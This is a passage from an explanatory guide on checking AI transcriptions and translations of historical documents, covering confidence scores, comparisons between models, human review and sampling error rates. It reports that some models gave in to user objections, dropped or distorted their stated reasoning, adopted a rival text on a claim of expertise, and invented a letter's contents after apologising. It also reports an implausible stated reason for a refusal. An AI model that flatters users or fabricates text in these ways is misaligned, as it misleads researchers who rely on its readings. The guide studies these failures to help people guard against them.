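A defence based on grammar can be just as unreliable. In the Spanish will discussed earlier, a model might defend "hijo mayor" (eldest son) by claiming that "mayor" is masculine and so must go with "hijo", but "mayor" has the same form for a daughter. A user can disprove this claim with a grammar book, but can check the claim about the missing crossbar only by looking at the page.

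There is less evidence on whether a model's stated reasons reflect how it reached its answer. A false reason in the 2023 experiment shows that the explanation was wrong, but it doesn't show what produced the answer. Kim and Khashabi report that models that gave in seldom apologised, but distorted or dropped their original reasoning to match the user's objection. They also cite *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues on unfaithful explanations.

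In *The Presence of Absence*, the historian Lorna Waddington (2026) recounts that ChatGPT refused to draw a German soldier from 1940 but agreed to draw one from 1941. It explained that 1940 was more closely associated with Nazi ideology. That explanation is hard to take at face value, since Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941.

Unlike the earlier experiments on Greek and Arabic books, a model's written explanation doesn't measure how much the model relied on the image to produce a word. The explanation is still useful if it mentions something visible, such as a missing crossbar, because the user then knows what to look for.

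### Cases from historical documents

There is very little direct evidence of how models respond when a user disputes a transcription or translation, although popular advice encourages users to argue with models. The Gazette's *How to use AI tools for family history research*, for instance, tells readers to push back and ask follow-up questions. None of the experiments described above tested how models respond to such challenges, and the published cases below are similar but not exact examples.

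Rockenberger (2023) tried GPT-4 on a letter that the Norwegian astronomer Christopher Hansteen wrote to his wife in 1828. The model misread the heading "Tobolsk 18. Oktober 1828" as "Tübingen 15 October 1818" and declined to transcribe the rest. Rockenberger then explained who had written the letter and asked for the first two lines. The model responded with an apology for its "oversight" and an affectionate opening in German, addressed to "Christe".

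The letter is in Dano-Norwegian, is addressed to Hansteen's wife, Johanne Cathrine Andrea, and opens by thanking her for two letters. Rockenberger suggests that the model wrote what a husband of the period would be expected to write. This was a second request with more context, not a dispute over a reading. But while the first reply admitted that the model could not read the handwriting, the second gave an apology and a completely invented text.

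Rockenberger next gave GPT-4 a rival transcription of ten lines from a German book printed in 1674, which the model had already transcribed with some errors. Rockenberger told the model that the rival version, from Transkribus, was the work of an expert tool, and asked it to improve its own version by learning from it. The model returned the Transkribus text, labelled as an improved version. Rockenberger notes that the Transkribus text was not completely accurate, so any errors in it now seemed to be confirmed by a second transcription.

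Waddington's exchanges concern facts rather than readings. ChatGPT named the wrong author for *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book of 1938, and corrected itself when Waddington objected. In the same session, it correctly said that Goebbels mentioned the book in his diary. In a later session, it said that Goebbels had never mentioned it. A model can therefore give a right answer in one conversation and a wrong one in a later conversation, even when nobody has objected.

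In an example published in the newsletter Humane Ingenuity, Gemini noted without being asked that the name "Miss Davis" in a handwritten letter might also be "Davin" or "Savin". A reader can compare these alternatives with the page. Asking "What else could this word be?" may therefore be more useful than asking "Are you sure?", although one example can't show how often such a list would include the right reading.

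### Asking again in a new conversation

When a user disputes a reading in the same conversation, the model's input includes both its first answer and the user's objection. Gemma's results suggest that each can distort the reply. Starting a new conversation with only the image removes both.

There is further evidence that it matters whose answer the model thinks it is checking. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in a model's own reply or in the user's message, then measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The "self-correction blind spot" is

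blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate falls when an error is in its own reply rather than in the user's message. For example, a model that recovered from 60 per cent of the errors planted in the user's message but only 21 per cent of those in its own reply would have a blind spot of 65 per cent. The average was 64.5 per cent for 14 open models without step-by-step reasoning, and the figure for Claude Sonnet 4 was 41.4 per cent. Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the average by 89 per cent, so the models could often correct the error but did not start to do so.

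The blind spot may matter less for current models, since Tsui found little or none of it in models that reason before answering. In the experiment, unlike in a disputed reading, nobody challenged the model when the error was in its own reply. A user asking "Are you sure?" might have the same effect as "Wait".

The results were much worse for errors that models made themselves. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of these when the researcher presented them as the user's text. If a user pastes a transcription into a new conversation as their own text, the model will therefore probably miss most of its errors. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends reviewing a model's work in a separate session, partly to avoid the blind spot, but does not measure whether a separate session avoids it.

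It is better to leave the first reading out altogether. The historian could upload the image again and ask for a transcription of the line, without mentioning the dispute. Another option is to ask the model to describe the last letter of the surname and compare it with other letters on the page. If the question has to name the candidates, it should give both "Mac" and "Mae" without indicating who proposed which. That resembles the side-by-side test, in which models abandoned fewer right answers than they did after most objections, though still 31 per cent. (If the chat program remembers earlier conversations, the historian should switch that off first.)

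The same model may well repeat its mistake in a new conversation, because the image and the model's language prior haven't changed. A second "Mac" is therefore weak evidence that the name is Mac. If the model reads "Mae" instead, the reading is unstable, but this doesn't prove that "Mae" is right, since Gemma also changed some hidden answers when it had received no advice.

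## Confidence scores, repeated runs and second models as warning signs

A model that writes "Mac" for "Mae" may have given "Mae" some probability too, and a different model may transcribe the name correctly. A program can detect this uncertainty or the disagreement between models without knowing the right answer, so a reviewer can check a short list of words instead of the whole page. A good warning sign catches most errors without flagging many correct words.

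### Token probabilities

Some companies give programmers the probability of each token a model writes, though ordinary chat windows don't show it. Many words consist of several tokens, so a program has to combine their probabilities to score a word. *Pisets* (2026), which describes a speech recognition system that uses Whisper, reports that using the lowest token probability or multiplying all of them worked better than averaging. The system marks each word that scores below a chosen threshold as uncertain.

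A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the model is right. Of the words with a score of 90 per cent, nine in ten should be correct. The usual measure sorts words into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

expected calibration error = Σ (n_k / N) × |accuracy_k − confidence_k|

where n_k is the number of words in group k and N is the total.

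A well-calibrated confidence score may still not help a reviewer find errors. If a model gets 98 per cent of words right and gives every word a score of 98 per cent, its calibration is perfect, but the reviewer can't use the scores to decide which words to check. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5, and scores that rank every correct answer above every wrong one would give 1.

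Token probability can also miss plausible substitutions, because an error that comes from the language prior is a word the model expects, and so often has a high probability. In the earlier example, the model gave "Mac" a probability of 83 per cent when the last letter of "Mae" was visible, and 95 per cent when a stain hid it. A threshold of 90 per cent would flag "Mac" only when the letter was visible.

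In *Digitizing Nepal's Written Heritage* (2025), a confidence score missed about three quarters of a model's wrong tokens on Old Nepali manuscripts. The score flagged a token as doubtful when the two most likely options had similar probabilities. It caught 236 of the 941 wrong tokens. For 127 of those 236, the correct token was among the model's top three, so a reviewer could have picked it from a list.

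Kaltchenko (2025), in *Entropy Heat-Mapping*, got a better result from GPT-4o on scanned mathematical papers. A program calculated each token's entropy,

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

over the five or ten likeliest tokens, treating all the others as one. Entropy is zero when the model gives all the probability to one token, and rises as the probability spreads out. It is 0.65 bits for the legible "Mae" and only 0.28 for the stained one. The program averaged entropy over short stretches of text, typically ten tokens, and highlighted the highest. Kaltchenko reports that these passages contained the vast majority of the errors, but the test used only a small set of pages.

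In translation, a word may get a low probability just because another word would also be correct, as when "refused" and "declined" split the probability between them. Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, tested token probability, entropy and five ways of asking a model which words it was sure of, on translations from English into five languages by two older models. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of wrong tokens found with the share of flags that were right. Every method's average F1 was between 0.10 and 0.17, compared with about 0.05 for random flags.

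### Asking the model how sure it is

Users who can't see token probabilities can ask the model for a confidence score, but the answer may hardly vary. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) had two small models identify dishes in 100 photographs. Qwen2-VL-2B stated an average confidence of 87 to 90 per cent whatever the image quality. When Ferdous greatly reduced the resolution, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, while its token probability reached 0.95. But on very dark images, accuracy fell from 99 to 22 per cent while average token probability fell by less than 6 points. Screening for dark images before transcription would therefore help a project with underexposed scans.

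Newer models' stated confidence is also a weak warning sign of errors. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite extract names, dates and amounts from invoices and advertising order forms. The AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.55 to 0.74. In one case, Gemini gave a form's print date instead of its issue date, with a stated confidence of 94 per cent. Some of the errors, like this one, came from picking the wrong value rather than misreading the text, so the figures may not apply to plain transcription.

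*Reading Between the Lines* (Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues, 2025) compared several signals on questions about text in images and videos. The table shows how often each signal led to the right decision, which was to answer when the model's answer was correct and to abstain when it was wrong.

| Signal | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Stated confidence from 1 to 5 | 60.4% | 45.5% |
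| Agreement among five runs | 64.6% | 71.4% |
| Instruction to answer "I don't know" if unsure | 42.7% | 50.4% |
| Classifiers trained on the model's internal states | 75.0% | 72.7% |

Qwen got more than half of the questions wrong, so refusing all of them would have scored roughly 57 per cent. Token probability did only modestly better, and the instruction to admit doubt had almost no effect because Qwen rarely followed it. The classifiers did best, but they need access to the model's internals and examples with known answers. When Yao and colleagues tested the classifiers on material of a different kind from the training data, they often did worse than agreement among runs.

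### Accepting only readings that pass a test

Some systems release a reading only if it passes a test, and send the rest to a person or a stronger model. *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests how consistent a reading is across small changes to the image. The model reads the original and four copies, each slightly shifted, cropped or rescaled. The program discards any output too long for the space the writing occupies. It then releases the most common reading if at least three outputs remain, at least half of them match exactly and the others are not too different.

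Gong and colleagues compared this with a token-probability threshold that released a similar share of readings. On 3,000 images of short pieces of text, mostly single words, the character error rates (CERs) were:

| Model | All readings | Token-probability threshold | Image-change test | Share released by image-change test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 110.5% | 30.9% | 8.4% | 89.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.4% | 7.6% | 3.7% | 94.9% |
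| GLM-OCR | 6.3% | 4.4% | 4.0% | 95.7% |

The image-change test nearly eliminated runaway text. The number of LLaVA-Phi3 outputs with at least two character errors for every character in the correct text fell from about 101 to one. For GLM-OCR, a model built for OCR, the test was only slightly better than the token-probability threshold. When timed with LLaVA-Phi3, it took 4.5 times as long as a single reading.

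Even among the readings released from LLaVA-Phi3, only 77 per cent matched the image exactly, compared with 13 per cent of those withheld. A plausible substitution can pass the check because moving the image by a few pixels doesn't change the model's language prior.

Other systems promise a maximum error rate among the readings they accept. A program scores a sample with known answers and finds the lowest threshold at which

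(1 + errors accepted) / (1 + readings accepted) ≤ target error rate

Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, found that accepting only items with high confidence scores often fails to keep the error rate within a chosen target. The test used 13,859 items that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from the OCR text of 800 receipts, with a target error rate of 10 per cent. Even when Gurram developed the confidence score and set the acceptance threshold on separate receipts, the error rate among accepted items exceeded the target in nearly half of the trials, although it averaged 9.6 per cent. The system accepted only 32 per cent of the items.

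One reason is that items on the same receipt tend to be right or wrong together, which roughly halved the effective size of the sample. The same is probably true of words in one person's handwriting, so a thousand checked words from one letter are weaker evidence about a collection than a thousand from many letters. When Gurram required a guarantee that allowed for this, the system could accept only 6 per cent of the items.

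### Repeated runs of one model

If a program runs the same model several times with random sampling, the share of runs that produce a word is a rough estimate of that word's probability, so it can miss the same errors as the probability itself. If the probability of "Mac" is about 83 per cent, five runs would all produce it 40 per cent of the time. At about 95 per cent, they would do so 78 per cent of the time.

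Repeated runs expose readings that vary, but not errors the model makes every time, such as Marker's identical rewrites of the Nova Scotia report. In the test on invoices and order forms, Jin and colleagues found that agreement among five runs had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.73. That was no better overall than stated confidence, which needs only one run.

Repeated runs can reveal an unstable reading when the temperature setting allows some randomness. Source Library got identical runaway Hebrew text from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in repeated runs at temperature zero. At 0.3, the model's three outputs for each Hebrew page all differed, though the trial covered only a few pages.

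Comparing runs word by word is better than counting identical pages, because the count doesn't show how much the other pages differ. Gemini 3 Flash had the same share of identical pages, 44 per cent, in Arabic and Sanskrit. But its Sanskrit runs differed in only about 30 characters out of 1,700, while its three readings of one Arabic page were 17 per cent alike.

Unusually long output from a single run can also be a warning sign. Source Library suggests rerunning any page whose output is more than three times the collection's median length. This would catch the runaway Hebrew text but not a short invented sentence.

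### Double keying and independent errors

Archives and publishers used second readers long before language models. In *double keying*, two people type the same text separately, a program compares the two versions, and someone checks each difference against the source. The method works well if the typists make their mistakes independently. If each gets 2 per cent of words wrong at random, the probability that both get the same word wrong is

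0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004

or 0.04 per cent. In 10,000 words, each typist would make 200 errors, but they would both be wrong on only about four words. Even then, the comparison would miss the error only if they had typed the same wrong word. The reviewer would have about 400 differences to check.

In practice, errors cluster on difficult words. Suppose all of them fall in the hardest tenth of the text, where each typist gets 20 per cent of words wrong. Each still has an overall error rate of 2 per cent, but both are wrong on 4 per cent of the hard words, or 0.4 per cent of the text. That is ten times the 0.04 per cent expected if errors were spread evenly, even though neither typist influenced the other. Shared habits raise the rate further. If both typists expect "Votes" in a sentence about Congress, they may both type it for "Vetos", and the comparison will show no difference.

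### Disagreement between models

Humphries applied the same idea to language models in *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*. The test used the 10,060 words of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century English records on which Gemini 3 Pro had made 139 errors, not counting capitals and punctuation. Humphries compared that transcription with those by Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 and flagged each place where either differed from it.

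This produced 374 flags, about seven a page, covering roughly 4 per cent of the text. They marked 106 of the 139 errors (76 per cent). The other 268 were false alarms, so about two flags in seven marked an error. If a reviewer resolved every flag correctly, the word error rate (WER) would fall to 0.33 per cent. Under the strict count, which includes capitals and punctuation, it would still be 3.53 per cent.

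All three models agreed on the remaining 33 errors. If the other two had made mistakes independently and at a similar rate to Gemini 3 Pro, we would expect all three to share fewer than one of its 139 errors, but they shared nearly a quarter. About a third of the shared errors were modernised or corrected spellings, such as "Moose" for "Mooss". Another third were mainly page numbers and damaged words, and the models often marked the damage differently from the reference text. The rest included three wrong dates or numbers, five omissions and two additions. A wrong date that all three models agree on is a serious problem for a historian, because there is no disagreement to prompt a check.

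Humphries left the decisions to a person because automatic correction no longer helped. When one recent model edited another's transcription, it tended to introduce as many errors as it fixed. The comparison also requires a second model that reads the material well. A reader who commented on the post had found no other model as good as Gemini at reading Polish handwriting, so they could only compare two versions of Gemini.

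Two models from the same company are likely to share more errors than two from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. With three wrong options, random choices would match a third of the time, but two related Llama models from Meta matched 97 per cent of the time. Models from the same developer agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models. Two highly accurate models may therefore miss more of each other's errors than their low error rates suggest.

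### Voting and agreement scores

Accepting whatever most models write, without human review, risks losing correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model chose the correct answer, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option. In transcription, a vote could likewise discard the one correct "Mae", whereas a reviewer would see it in a list of disagreements.

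Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus Entropy*, use agreement to judge whole outputs. Several models transcribe the same image, and a program measures how many edits separate each pair of transcriptions. If they are similar, it combines them, giving more weight to those closest to the others. If they are far apart, a stronger model reads the image again with the earlier attempts as context. (The formula as printed doesn't quite fit this description. In the paper's own example, three outputs with one small difference score 1.09, but three identical outputs would score slightly higher, at 1.10, although a high score is meant to indicate disagreement.)

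On 1,000 PDF pages that people had graded for accuracy, the agreement score sorted pages by quality better than a model acting as judge did, with F1 scores of 48 to 51 out of 100 compared with 36 to 40. However, GPT-4o as judge was better at identifying the most accurate pages, scoring 72 compared with 57.

The full method, which sent 7.3 per cent of the inputs to the stronger model, scored 907 out of 1,000 on a standard OCR test, compared with 888 for the best single model. Without the stronger model it scored 902, so most of the gain came from combining the transcriptions. The 8.2 per cent improvement in the paper's introduction is the increase from the average single-model score, 852, to the method's best result, 922.

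### Traditional OCR as a second reader

A second model is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first, even if it makes more of them. If the source contains the misspelling "prbolem" and a VLM writes "problem", traditional OCR will usually copy the misspelling, and the difference will show a reviewer which word to check. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that the wrong words VLMs wrote were more often real words than those written by traditional recognisers. Only the VLMs got stuck repeating text or switched to the wrong script.

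To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a VLM gets 200 of 10,000 words wrong. A second, equally accurate VLM repeats 50 of those errors, a share close to that in Humphries's test. A traditional OCR program gets 1,000 words wrong but repeats only 10 of the first VLM's errors.

| Second reader | Words flagged | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another VLM | About 300 | 150 | 50 |
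| Traditional OCR | About 1,200 | 190 | 10 |

The OCR program catches more errors, but the reviewer has four times as many words to check. The extra checking may be worthwhile for a scholarly edition but not for a search index. The reviewer can reduce the work by checking only the differences in names, dates and numbers, where errors do the most harm.

A second reader is useless if its error rate is too high. On the Arabic books in Karamolegkou and colleagues' study, Tesseract had a median WER of 77.8 per cent, so a comparison would have flagged most of the text. Kraken, which had been trained on similar books, had a WER of 18.2 per cent. For handwriting, the equivalent is a dedicated handwriting recogniser, preferably one trained on the collection.

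Adding a different kind of transcription system doesn't help if the ink is too faint for both systems. On the Virginia draft discussed earlier, GPT-4o and Transkribus both missed Lord Dunmore's name.

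## Checking the output against the source

A second model can point out doubtful words, but only a comparison with the page, image or recording can show whether they are correct. How much to compare depends on how the text will be used.

### How accurate the text needs to be

| Use | Errors that do most harm | Minimum check |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a collection | Failed pages, wrong names | Automatic checks on every page and a random sample |
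| Counting or mapping records | Skipped entries, wrong figures | An entry count for every page and a random sample of each field |
| Quoting a passage | Any wrong word | Every letter of the passage and the sentences around it |
| Publishing an edition | Any departure from the source | The whole text, by at least two people |

Errors are acceptable in a search index because a reader who finds a page can read the page itself. The Active History article suggests that a search index is what most archive researchers need. A quotation has to be right because few readers will look up the manuscript.

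FromThePage repeats a rule of thumb from Humphries based on the character error rate (CER). At 3 per cent a transcription is a first draft at best, at 1 per cent it needs close proofreading, and at 0.5 per cent it needs something more like copy-editing. The same passage equates 0.5 per cent with one or two wrong characters a page, which is too low, since a page of 1,800 characters would have nine.

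The Taylor-Fillmore editor would let a model type only the first draft of a letter's transcription. According to American University, the transcriber proofreads the draft against the manuscript, each of the two editors then does the same, and the director settles any remaining questions. If a word is unclear in the scan, an editor may travel to the archive to see the original. The editor would keep all these checks, so using a model would save typing time but very little checking time.

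### Before the run

A transcription is easier to check if the user saves the image at full resolution, including the margins, under a name that identifies the document and page. The user can then ask the model to keep the source's spelling and line breaks and to mark any word it can't read. The line breaks let a checker count lines.

The prompt should also list the changes the model may make. The DAISY Consortium allowed only three: removing running headers and page numbers, rejoining words split at the end of a line, and marking up the layout. It did not allow the model to substitute synonyms or standardise names. Polmanarkivet, a small Swedish archive, similarly does not use AI to modernise historical spelling without notice, and it leaves gaps and unreadable sections as they are.

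Working in small portions can make the output more accurate and easier to check. Students at Carleton College got more reliable results from Gemini when they gave it one page at a time or split up dense pages. A missing line is also easier to notice in a short output. The text is best divided between entries or paragraphs, because a model given only part of a sentence has to infer the rest.

It helps to store an untouched copy of the first output, with the prompt, the date and the exact model version, so that later versions can be compared with it. Running the same model again may not be possible. A reader of Humphries's newsletter, Generative History, pointed out in 2026 that Google had already shut down the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro.

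Instructions reduce errors but don't remove them, as DAISY's repeated runs showed. In *Double Triangle Annotation*, Yi (2026) had four models extract entries from the *Guides Rosenwald*, French medical directories of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The prompt told them to copy the exact spelling, including accents, and to include every doctor. Three models still wrote "Douville" for a Dr Douvillé, whose accent had printed as a faint dot, and the fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, left out the entry.

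### How well people notice errors

A checker who only reads through the output will miss many errors, especially if they don't know the source's language or script well. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C. Each visitor saw four short Spanish messages with English translations, two of which contained an error. They rated each translation and chose which of two pictures matched the message. One faulty translation read "Write letters and signs of many languages" instead of "I stepped on letters and signs of many languages".

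| Knowledge of Spanish | Visitors | Noticed awkward English | Noticed a changed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | No | No |
| Some | 353 | Yes | No |
| High | 36 | Yes | Yes |

"No" means the group did not rate the faulty translations significantly lower than the correct ones. Some individuals may still have noticed the errors, particularly in the small group without Spanish. But when an error pointed to the wrong picture, visitors with little or no Spanish chose the right picture less often, and the type of error had no significant effect on visitors' confidence. A historian who can't read a script faces much the same problem when checking a transcription of it.

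Reviewers who know the material catch more errors, but they still miss some. *For the record*, a review of speech recognition in dentistry and other healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in draft notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent, and that omissions may be particularly hard to find. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025), an AI draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the invented treatment, and the least experienced left it in. Because this was a single error, it can't be used to estimate a detection rate.

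Checkers also make mistakes. In *More efficient manual review of automatically transcribed tabular data* (Pedersen, Johansen and colleagues, 2023), several people independently reviewed 9,000 machine-transcribed codes from Norwegian records. They disagreed on 8.96 per cent, so at least one reviewer was wrong or unsure about roughly one code in eleven. On a directory page that Yi tested, one checker accidentally left an entire entry blank. The checked text had a CER of 1.8 per cent, higher than the 1.4 per cent that one of the two models reached without a checker.

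None of these studies measured how many plausible substitutions an experienced reader of old handwriting would catch in a model's transcription. FromThePage's *Is That Transcription Really Human?* (2025) calls spot-checking such text "fiendishly difficult", but that judgment comes from the company's experience, not a measurement.

Checking is difficult partly because a fluent transcription changes what the checker expects to see. Courts have met the same problem with poor recordings, and judges tell jurors to listen for themselves and use the police transcript only as an aid. But *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming* (Fraser and Kinoshita, 2021) describes a 2011 experiment, based on a real trial, in which an inaccurate transcript influenced what people heard even when they listened carefully. A transcription probably has the same influence on a checker reading a faded word.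 Yi also cites a 2025 study by Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara in which people who saw a model's labels became more confident and tended to defer to the model, but worked no faster.

### Comparing the text with the image

A reviewer can first check for completeness by counting the lines, entries and marginal notes on the image before opening the transcription, then counting them in the output. Yi's test page had 40 entries in the left column and 36 in the right, so a count would have shown that Claude had skipped one. Totals can still match if the model leaves out one entry and invents another, so it helps to compare the first and last words of each entry too.

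The next step is to mark every name, date, number, negation and rare word on the image, and to check those first. The language prior is least reliable for names, numbers and rare words, and a one-letter error in a negation can reverse the meaning, as when "not" becomes "now". The marks should be made on the image because a list taken from the output won't include anything the model left out.

To check a marked word, the checker covers the transcription, reads the image, says or types what is on the page, and then compares the two. For a quotation or an edition, the checker does this with every line. Two people can share the work, with one reading aloud from the image while the other follows the transcription. When there are many pages, software can show image and text side by side with doubtful words highlighted in both, as Humphries does in *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy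 Improves Significantly*, but the checker should still look at the image first.

According to FromThePage, the Library of Virginia is not especially comfortable giving volunteers AI drafts to correct, but is interested in running a model after people have transcribed a page, to find pages that need another look. This preference fits the evidence on expectation. Transcribing by hand first takes far more labour than correcting a draft, so it suits a small and important collection better than three million pages of microfilm.

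A transcriber can compare a doubtful letter with clear examples of the same letter in the same hand, then ask someone who has not seen the model's reading, or a model in a new conversation, to read the word. If the word is still uncertain, it should be marked as such. The Valdosta State University Archives' *AI Prompt Library* tells staff to remove invented or uncertain details from AI output. That is sensible for a catalogue description, but deleting an uncertain word from a transcription would leave an unmarked gap.

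Even a second reader may not resolve an ambiguous source. In Yi's test, the directory had "Taibout" with a hyphen at a line break, and three of the four models wrote "Taitbout". Because the fourth wrote something else, the word went to a human checker, who also chose "Taitbout". Yi calls the word a surname, but it appears where the entry gives the address, and Paris has a rue Taitbout. The models and the checker may therefore have supplied the familiar street name.

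A translation needs the same check on its transcription first, and then a check by someone who reads the language.

### A worked example

Take an invented entry from a trader's daybook, with a stain over one word and a note in the margin:

| Place | On the page | Model's transcription |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | Mr. Mae paid 15 dollars | Mr. Mac paid 15 dollars |
| Line 2 | for furrs. He has not settled | for furs. He has now settled |
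| Line 3 | for the Mooss hide. His brother | for the Moose hide. His brother |
| Line 4 | (stain) will pay in May. | John will pay in May. |
| Margin | Paid 3 June | (nothing) |

The checker counts four lines and a marginal note on the image, but finds only the four lines in the output. The note is missing. The checker then covers the transcription, reads the names, numbers and negations from the image, and works through the remaining words. The log looks like this:

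| Place | Model's text | Checked text | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | (nothing) | Paid 3 June | Note on the page, missing from the output |
| Line 1 | Mac | Mae | Last letter has a closed loop, like the e in "settled" |
| Line 1 | 15 | 15 | Both digits clear, no change |
| Line 2 | now | not | Last letter is a crossed t |
| Line 4 | John | [illegible] | Stain covers the whole word |
| Line 2 | furs | furrs | Writer's spelling |
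| Line 3 | Moose | Mooss | Writer's spelling |

The checked text is: "Mr. Mae paid 15 dollars for furrs. He has not settled for the Mooss hide. His brother [illegible] will pay in May. [In the margin: Paid 3 June]"

In the model's version, the customer had already paid for the hide, but in the original he still owed for it when the trader wrote the entry, and the marginal note records a payment on 3 June. For a search index, only the wrong surname and the missing note would matter much, and "Moose" might even help someone searching for the animal.

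Each row of a real log would also include the checker's initials and the date. The row for "15" is worth keeping because it shows that someone checked the figure. If another entry names the brother as John, an editor can add the name in a note, but it remains an inference. The Havana prison project described by Sanjurjo records readings from the page and inferences in separate fields, with the evidence for each inference. It also has two readings made without sight of each other, and records corrections in sequence instead of overwriting the earlier text.

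### Estimating the errors that remain

When a collection is too large to check in full, a random sample gives an estimate of its error rate. If a proportion p of the names are wrong, the probability of finding no errors in n randomly chosen names is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

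By the *rule of three*, a checker who finds no errors in 300 names can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. If the true rate were higher, a sample with no errors would occur less than one time in 20.

Yi's benchmark shows that a small sample without errors is weak evidence of a low error rate. Two models agreed on roughly 11,000 directory fields, which the system accepted without review. People checked 60 of these, one from each column of print, and found no errors. By the rule of three, up to 5 per cent of the accepted fields, or about 550, could still be wrong. Yi expected fewer than one error in 250 accepted fields, but confirming that would take an error-free sample of about 750.

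If the sample does contain errors, a larger number replaces the three:

| Errors found | Number to divide by sample size | Upper limit for 300 names |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 7.8 | 2.6% |
| 6 | 11.8 | 3.9% |

Suppose a checker finds six wrong names in a random sample of 300 from a collection of 5,000 names. The best estimate is that 2 per cent of the collection, or 100 names, are wrong, but there could be nearly 200. That error rate may be acceptable for a search index, though not for a published list of victims. If the six errors have a common cause, such as one clerk's way of writing e, the project can look for the same error throughout the collection. It then needs a new random sample to estimate how many errors remain.

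The calculation depends on how the project draws the sample. The first 300 names, or 300 from one volume, may all be in one easily read hand. Errors also cluster by page, as they did by receipt in Gurram's test, so the 300 names should come from as many pages as possible. Choosing random positions on the images is better than choosing random names in the output, which leaves out any names the model skipped. If the checker notices only four out of five errors, finding none in a sample of 300 gives a limit of 1.25 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

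A sample is a poor way to find rare, severe failures. Suppose a model invents all the text on ten pages out of 2,000, and every page has ten names. Only 0.5 per cent of the names are wrong, so the collection could easily pass a test that allows a 1 per cent error rate. A checker who reads 30 random pages in full has an 86 per cent chance of missing all ten bad pages. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, the checker would have to read about 520. A program should therefore screen every page for empty, repetitive or unusually long output, and for too few lines. A short invented page can still pass those tests, so it helps to have a person quickly compare the opening words of each page with its image.

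### Labelling and citation

Institutions increasingly ask for disclosure, but they differ in how much detail they want. The US National Archives and Records Administration's *Attribution Type* describes a public catalogue label that identifies transcriptions, OCR text, tags and translations as "AI / Machine Generated". The label alone doesn't show which model produced the text or whether anyone has checked it. The National Archives of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) transparency statement* promises to declare all use of AI, and lists transcription among the institution's internal uses.

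Other guidance calls for more record-keeping. University of Virginia Library's *Archives and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a statement by its special collections department, requires that AI output used for discovery or description be traceable to specific source items. Under Valdosta State University Archives' *AI Assisted Workflows*, staff should be ready to document the tool, the task and the human review. Sanjurjo's project records the model, version and date for every value, and whether a person has verified it. Keeping this record for each value is the most useful of these practices because a reader can tell a checked name from an unchecked one on the same page.

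Historians' professional bodies have been slower to address transcription. The American Historical Association's *Guiding Principles for Artificial Intelligence in History Education* (2025) cover teaching and leave research to the association's Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence in History Research and Publications. The committee began a two-year term in 2025 and is to propose guidelines or professional standards.

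A statement published by the Simpson Center (2026) cautions against giving transcription and translation to language models, because historians gain their expertise in an archive partly by doing this work. Checking the output also requires that expertise, since a historian who never learns to read the handwriting can't compare a transcription with the page.

TCU's *Generative AI References in MLA Style* (2026) explains the August 2025 citation update from the Modern Language Association (MLA). An entry gives the prompt, tool, model, company, date and web address. Earlier MLA guidance also asks writers to acknowledge functional uses, such as translating words, in a note or in the text. For a machine-translated quotation, Seneca Polytechnic recommends including the original words and naming the tool as translator, so a reader who knows the original language can check the translation.

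A historian who quotes a machine transcription should first cite the document itself, with its archive, shelf mark and page, because a citation of the model does not identify the manuscript. A note should then describe the transcription. For a partly checked letter, the note might give the model and version and continue: "transcribed 3 December 2026; names, dates and figures checked against the image by A.B.; remaining text unchecked." If the passage is a translation, the note should also name whoever checked the transcription it was made from, because a reader who sees "hijo" printed beside "son" cannot tell that the manuscript has "hija" (daughter).
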